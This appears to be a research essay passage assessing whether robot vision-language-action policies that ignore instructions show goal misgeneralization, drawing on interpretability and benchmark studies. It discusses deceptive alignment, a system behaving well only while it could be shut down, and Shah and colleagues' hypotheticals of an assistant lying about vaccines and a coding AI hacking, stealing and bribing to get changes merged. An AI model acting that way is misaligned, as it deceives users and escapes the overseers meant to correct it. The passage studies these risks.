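Another approach is to look at what a policy does when it fails to achieve the outcome. An arm that was trying to get the dressing into the basket should detect that its gripper is empty. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which OpenVLA and π0.5 failed to detect this. The gripper closes without grasping anything, moves to the destination and opens there, as if it were holding the object. They call this state hallucination and describe it as acting on a false belief about the object.

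A false belief would support the view that the policy has a goal, because an arm that wrongly believes it holds the bottle may still be trying to deliver it. Lee and colleagues found features that became strongly active around these failures. When they retrained the policies to suppress those features and strengthen others linked to success, the hallucination rate fell by 21.7 percentage points on average and task success rose by 22.1 points.

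The features Lee and colleagues selected can't be the belief that the object is in the gripper, though. A feature with that meaning would be active both when the policy is holding the object and when it wrongly represents the object as held. They picked features that were more active in hallucinated failures than in successful runs, which tends to exclude such features. The ones they found are better described as signs that something has gone wrong. The behaviour also fits a policy that learned a sequence of movements and continues with the next one, since in the demonstrations a closed gripper near the object nearly always held it.

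A network that represented an outcome might also contain information about what the scene will look like later. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) sorted features into memorized ones, which are tied to particular episodes or objects; reactive ones, which follow the current situation; and predictive ones, which carry information about future states or movements. They compared three VLAs with four world-action models, which learn to predict future observations as well as actions. Predictive features were clearest in models that first predict the future and then base their actions on that prediction. Mai and colleagues describe this predictive structure as largely absent from VLAs that map images directly to movements.

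That is some evidence that VLAs don't represent outcomes, but it isn't decisive. The labels are based on when features are active and what they correlate with, so they don't show what the policies use. A system can also aim at an outcome without predicting anything, as a thermostat does with its set temperature.

There is good evidence that all five policies encode the words of their instructions. Four of them also contain states that determine which task they carry out, although some of those states may encode little more than the words. No experiment here shows a state that represents an outcome, and the finding that π0 maps object names to demonstrated locations is evidence that π0 has no such state. The π0.5 policy on the physical arm did follow the toy when it was moved, but a policy can do that by reacting to where the toy appears in the image, without representing the toy in the bowl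 as an outcome.

The grocery table raises a further difficulty because the scene there determines the task despite the instruction. Grant and colleagues state that their edits supply a task when there is no instruction, and that their experiments don't test whether an edit can override a competing instruction. To learn what makes the arm fetch the dressing, researchers would need to ask for the soup, find the activations that the look of the table produces, and change them until the arm fetches the soup. They could then see how the arm responds when they move the soup, and whether it still acts when the soup is already in the basket.

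## What robot failures can show about AI alignment

Robot policies that ignore their instructions would be evidence about AI alignment if this argument were sound:

1. A robot policy competently pursues a goal that nobody intended.
2. This happened because its training signal was correct but fitted more than one goal.
3. Developers of more capable systems will also use training signals that fit more than one goal.
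4. So those systems may competently pursue unintended goals too.

If the arm at the grocery table has the goal of getting the dressing into the basket, it is a small example of the problem, and what follows from it depends on whether the ambiguity in training persists. If the arm has memorized its movements, it has no unintended goal to generalize from. The recordings were correct but ambiguous either way, so the failure is still evidence about training data. Lian and colleagues removed the instructions and their model did almost as well, which shows how little the data required a policy to use language. Their result doesn't show what a policy learns when it doesn't need language.

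Evidence about data is still useful. LIBERO's designers didn't arrange its scenes to make robots ignore their instructions, but some policies scored above 90% on it while making little use of them. Developers of a more capable system could overlook a similar gap. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples "were deliberately designed to display goal misgeneralization", so those examples are little help in estimating how often it happens in practice. They would like researchers to estimate what fraction of the features that stay constant in training lead to a wrong goal when they later change. Robot benchmarks that vary positions, objects and wording one at a time come close to this, but they count every kind of failure, so they can't measure how often policies learn a wrong goal.

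### Whether the ambiguity persists

The failure at the grocery table is easy to fix by recording a few demonstrations of fetching the soup. More capable systems will presumably train on much more varied data, which should remove many such gaps. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that training may favour goals that are simple to represent, so a model could learn "follow instructions" rather than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, a policy trained on thousands of scenes might learn to obey its instructions because that is simpler than storing a task for every scene.

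On the other side, Shah and colleagues argue that it is hard to foresee which kinds of variety will matter. They imagine an AI assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life and learned to book restaurants. When the pandemic comes, she asks for a video call. The assistant understands the request but tries to talk her into a restaurant by lying to her about vaccines. Its developers would probably not have thought of "there is no pandemic" as a feature of their training data. Ngo and colleagues expect broader training to remove many accidental correlations but not all of them. Many useful tasks involve acquiring resources, for example, so training could consistently reinforce that as a goal.

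Some features that stay constant in training may be impossible to vary. Shah and colleagues compare a system that does its task as intended with one that has a different goal but behaves well because it knows people might shut it down. The two behave identically during training. They would behave differently once nobody could shut them down, but developers can't safely collect demonstrations of that situation as they can of someone fetching soup. The robots provide no evidence about this harder case.

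Behavioural cloning also rules out two of the three routes to a wrong goal that Ngo and colleagues describe, because a cloned policy receives no reward. In one, the people or formulas that assign rewards consistently favour the wrong thing. In the other, the system learns to aim at the reward mechanism, for instance at the number a supervisor records. Only the third route, an accidental correlation in the training situations, resembles what happened at the grocery table.

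### How better skills can make things worse

Ngo and colleagues separate wrong goals from capability failures because the same improvement can have opposite effects on them. Suppose an arm asked for the soup aims for the soup in 30% of runs and for the dressing in 70%, and gets whatever it aims for half the time. It delivers soup in 15% of runs, dressing in 35%, and nothing in the rest. If better control lets it get what it aims for 90% of the time, it delivers soup in 27% of runs and dressing in 63%, so both correct and wrong deliveries nearly double. Had the arm always aimed for the soup, the same improvement would have raised its success from 50% to 90% without any wrong deliveries.

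If an arm replays a memorized motion, better control only makes it close the gripper more precisely on the old spot. To fix that failure, the arm has to learn to find objects. But fixing the memorized motion leaves the link between scene and task intact. If the arm learned to find the dressing anywhere on the table and still ignored the request for soup, it would have a wrong goal in a sense that it didn't before.

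### What each reading predicts

We can test the two readings by changing the training and then asking for the soup, with both the soup and the dressing in new places:

| Change in training | If the arm had memorized motions | If the arm had the goal of fetching the dressing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same recordings | Returns to the old spot, unless the larger model brings a better skill for finding objects | Fetches the dressing more reliably |
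| Groceries in more positions, still one task per scene | Begins to follow the dressing | Still fetches the dressing |
| Several tasks recorded in the same scene | Goes to where the soup stood in the recordings | Fetches the soup from its new place |

A larger model doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because in a scene with one task it can still succeed while ignoring the instruction. A larger pretrained model may understand the request better and still not act on it. Ngo and colleagues point out that training selects a model's goals for low loss and for properties such as simplicity, without particularly favoring the goals the developers intended.

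Fine-tuning may also damage the understanding a policy gets from a larger pretrained model. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that training on robot actions gradually distorts the pretrained link between vision and language. After this training, when a single object was on the table, the policy grasped it almost regardless of the instruction.

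Jiang and colleagues looked for such a change inside the network. They broke a policy's representations of its instructions, before and after fine-tuning, into 12 shared components. For each component they calculated how much of the variation only the scene could explain:

scene's own share = variance explained by scene and requested object together − variance explained by the object alone

If the scene and the requested object together explain 90% of the variation and the object alone explains 30%, the scene's own share is 60%. Jiang and colleagues calculated the object's own share in the same way. After fine-tuning, the scene's share had risen and the object's had fallen in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onward, though a probe could still detect the requested object. They don't claim that the change in shares causes the disobedience.

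The second change in the table, more varied positions, helps with a different problem. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites 2025 work by Xing and colleagues, which found that limited variety within datasets leads general-purpose robot policies to rely on irrelevant visual regularities. Varied positions should therefore discourage replay. But if every recording of the grocery table still shows someone fetching the dressing, the policy learns nothing about when to fetch the soup, so the task itself has to vary. Similarly, varied CoinRun levels alone didn't teach the agents to aim for the coin.

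Adding instructions works only if they ask for different things. Suppose the recordings of one scene carry ten equally common wordings of "put the dressing in the basket". The uncertainty about the instruction given the image rises from zero to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). But every wording goes with the same movement, so the instruction doesn't help to predict the movement, and a policy can ignore it without increasing its loss. Now suppose half the recordings show someone fetching the soup. At the moments when the two movements clearly differ, a policy that ignores the instruction has an extra loss of up to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. *JEPA-WAM* describes a method, DIAL, that uses a vision-language model to label unlabelled robot recordings. Such labels would help here only if the recordings in a scene already contained different tasks.

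Xu and colleagues propose first training the action expert on more balanced data, to make it less likely to learn visual shortcuts. This could change which solution the training reaches, but recordings from a scene with only one task would be as ambiguous as before.

Two existing results bear on the last row of the table. Fang and colleagues found that a real robot arm succeeded far more often after training on two demonstrations of each extra task. Both readings predict this, because the test scenes resembled the training ones. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 goes to where the requested object stood in that object's training scene, which is what we'd expect if π0 had memorized one place per instruction.

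### Comparing today's policies

Jiang and colleagues ran the same instruction swaps on two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict what the camera will see. The requested object was always visible and within reach. They recorded which object the policy made a committed attempt to get, and whether it completed the task:

| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
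|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM (world-action) | LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | LIBERO-Object | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Four policies with quite different designs fail in the same way, so the failure doesn't depend on one architecture. Their training data all pair each scene with one task, which supports the claim that ambiguous data cause the failure. But the policies have other things in common, such as learning from demonstrations, and their shared failure doesn't show which common feature is the cause.

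The world-action models are interesting because prediction is part of what a planner needs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict images isn't enough to make a policy follow instructions. This fits Ngo and colleagues' warning that better predictions don't correct a wrong goal. But it is a weak test of that warning because, as Jiang and colleagues describe the two models, neither chooses among plans by scoring the outcomes it predicts, and FastWAM makes no explicit predictions once it is running.

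Differences between the policies are much harder to interpret than their similarities. π0.5 went for the requested object more often than the others, which could be due to its pretraining data, its architecture or the details of its fine-tuning. In LIBERO-CF, X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, followed swapped instructions more often than OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on a model with 7 billion. The two also differ in their pretraining and in how they produce movements, so this result doesn't show that larger models are more prone to wrong goals.

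To learn how a policy's size affects these failures, researchers would need to train one architecture at several sizes on the same recordings and test each with swapped instructions and moved objects. Shah and colleagues suggest this kind of study, to measure how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. Fang and colleagues' experiment is a good example to follow because they added demonstrations and changed nothing else.

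### Hadshar's doubts and the evidence since

Scepticism about goal misgeneralization predates most of the robot evidence. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak and "reasonably speculative". She based the review on the literature and on interviews with six researchers, none of whom were sceptical about existential risk.

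One of her reasons was that every example she found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, sometimes with crude differences between training and test. The robot experiments are also demonstrations, and they don't document real-world harm. But the failure appears when someone asks the arm for something else in the same kitchen, which is a much more ordinary change than a coin in an odd place. Anyone who owned the arm would sooner or later do this.

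Hadshar also argued that researchers could see only how a system behaved, and so couldn't tell what goal it had learned, if any. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, told her much the same in an interview: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." Researchers can now examine a policy's internal states too. Grant and colleagues found states that determine which task a policy carries out, and changed the task by editing them. But nobody has shown that these states represent an outcome, so Hadshar's doubt still applies to the robots, though it is now narrower.

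Her remaining reason is that wrong goals and missing skills are hard to tell apart in practice. Her example is a system that learned to call a tumour malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph. It fails to recognize malignant tumours in more varied photographs, and we could call that a wrong rule or incompetence. She adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails like this. Robot tests that score attempts and completed tasks separately make it easier to tell the two apart. They also weaken her point about deployment, because a policy that completes 97% of its familiar tasks would pass any acceptance test that only repeats those tasks.

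Hadshar's explanations for the weak evidence include that current systems may not be goal-directed enough, or may not reason abstractly enough, for the phenomenon to appear. Ngo and colleagues' position is compatible with this, since they take no firm stance on whether existing networks represent goals and claim only that networks that do so will become much more common. Finding that a robot arm merely memorizes would therefore count for little against their view.

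She also considers whether the distinction matters, because a system that consistently acts as if it had a wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is inside it. This is true of a system whose behaviour we know in every situation we care about. But we usually know a robot's behaviour only in the training layout, where an arm with a wrong goal and an arm with a memorized motion look the same.

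### The policy that looked aligned

At least one robot builder has drawn safety lessons directly from training VLAs. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an engineering student at the University of Toronto, describes six weeks of work on the BEHAVIOR challenge. According to Stanford, the challenge has 50 household tasks and 10,000 demonstrations totalling more than 1,200 hours. The student's team had a final score of 1.78%.

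The post's main safety example is a policy that reached a low error on held-out recordings but mostly jittered in place when it controlled the robot. It had access to the robot's joint positions and had learned to continue a movement already under way, but not to start one. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions in up to 60% of training cases, which forced the policy to use its cameras.

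The error stayed low because starts from rest make up very little of each recording. The recordings average about 430 seconds. If the robot starts from rest ten times in a recording and each start lasts a fifth of a second, the starts take up 2 seconds, less than half a percent of the total. A policy that gets every start wrong therefore barely raises its average error. But when the policy controls the robot, it has to start from rest immediately, and it never gets past that first start.

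The author calls this specification gaming and compares it with deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. The post lists four parallels: the model did well on the evaluation data, it failed only in deployment, the standard metric missed the problem, and the model had in effect gamed its objective. The author adds that the model didn't intend to deceive anyone.

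I think the comparison misleads even with that caveat, because all four parallels hold for many models that have learned a shortcut. Deceptive alignment, as Ngo and colleagues describe it, also requires a goal that reaches beyond training and enough awareness to recognize when training is happening. A deceptively aligned system would perform well whenever it expected people to be watching, but this robot failed the first time anyone switched it on. A robot that jitters in place doesn't competently pursue anything, so this is a capability failure, much like that of Shah and colleagues' agent, which got stuck when it saw the world upside down.

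The example supports the claim about ambiguous training. In nearly every recorded moment, "continue the current movement" and "do the task" called for the same action, so the loss couldn't separate them. Testing a policy requires running it, because a policy can have low error on held-out recordings and still fail completely at the task.

The post also reports that, after training on 22 tasks, the robot sometimes backed away from a failed grasp, repositioned itself and tried again, although no demonstration showed this. Reaching the same outcome in a new way after a setback is some evidence of a goal. The Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the winning team's account, reports similar behavior and suggests a simpler explanation, that a policy trained on all 50 tasks reuses skills from other tasks to recover. But this team's robot often missed an object, closed its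 gripper and didn't try again. The team had to add a rule that opened the gripper whenever it had closed completely, and much of the reliable recovery came from that rule.

The student draws a more worrying conclusion, that the mechanism behind these recoveries is "exactly the same as dangerous emergence", so harmful behaviour could appear just as unexpectedly. The recoveries do show that a team can fail to predict what its policy will do, but not that harmful behaviour would arise by the same mechanism. If the winning team's explanation is right, the recoveries came from movements that people had demonstrated.

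The post also describes a robot that carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down. The policy chose its actions from the current view, with no record of what it had been doing. It did about three times better when it carried out 50 actions at a time, roughly two seconds of movement, without using new camera images in between. On navigation tasks, this raised success from about 30% to 100%. A policy that needs this help to get through a doorway is far from pursuing an unintended goal over hours or days.

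### Accidents and competent action towards a wrong end

A replayed motion is dangerous because it doesn't respond to what is in front of the arm. If someone's hand is where the bottle used to be, the gripper closes on the hand. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent that got stuck did less harm than one that followed the wrong guide, but this doesn't fully apply to physical robots, because a strong arm moving blindly can injure people without having any goal.

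*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, separates accidental harm from the pursuit of harmful goals. It reports that current robot models succeed about 80% to 90% of the time in controlled benchmarks. The institute argues that developers will have to fix ordinary failures anyway, because nobody would buy a robot that fails so often. It is more worried about robots that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm.

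Commercial pressure will probably remove the frequent failures but is less likely to remove rare ones. A policy that replays motions can do well in evaluations if the test layouts resemble the recordings. So replay can also produce the kind of failure that worries the institute.

Suppose a care robot has always brought sleeping tablets in one room, and the patient there asks for blood-pressure tablets. If the sleeping tablets are in their usual place, the robot brings them whether it is replaying a motion or has the wrong goal. If a nurse notices the mistake and moves them to another shelf, a robot that replays a motion comes back with nothing, or with whatever is in the old place, while a robot with the wrong goal finds the sleeping tablets. If the nurse puts them behind a closed door, the robot with the wrong goal opens it if it is capable enough. As that robot's skills improve, people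 have fewer obstacles they can use to stop it, whereas better perception would make the replaying robot safer.

Shah and colleagues imagine a much more capable system with a wrong goal. A company trains a coding system on people's judgements of its work, and the system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts its changes. At first the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once the system is capable enough, it hacks into other computers, steals money and bribes people to click. They consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen. The system in the story takes many different actions to reach one outcome, a pattern that appears only in fragments in the robot experiments.
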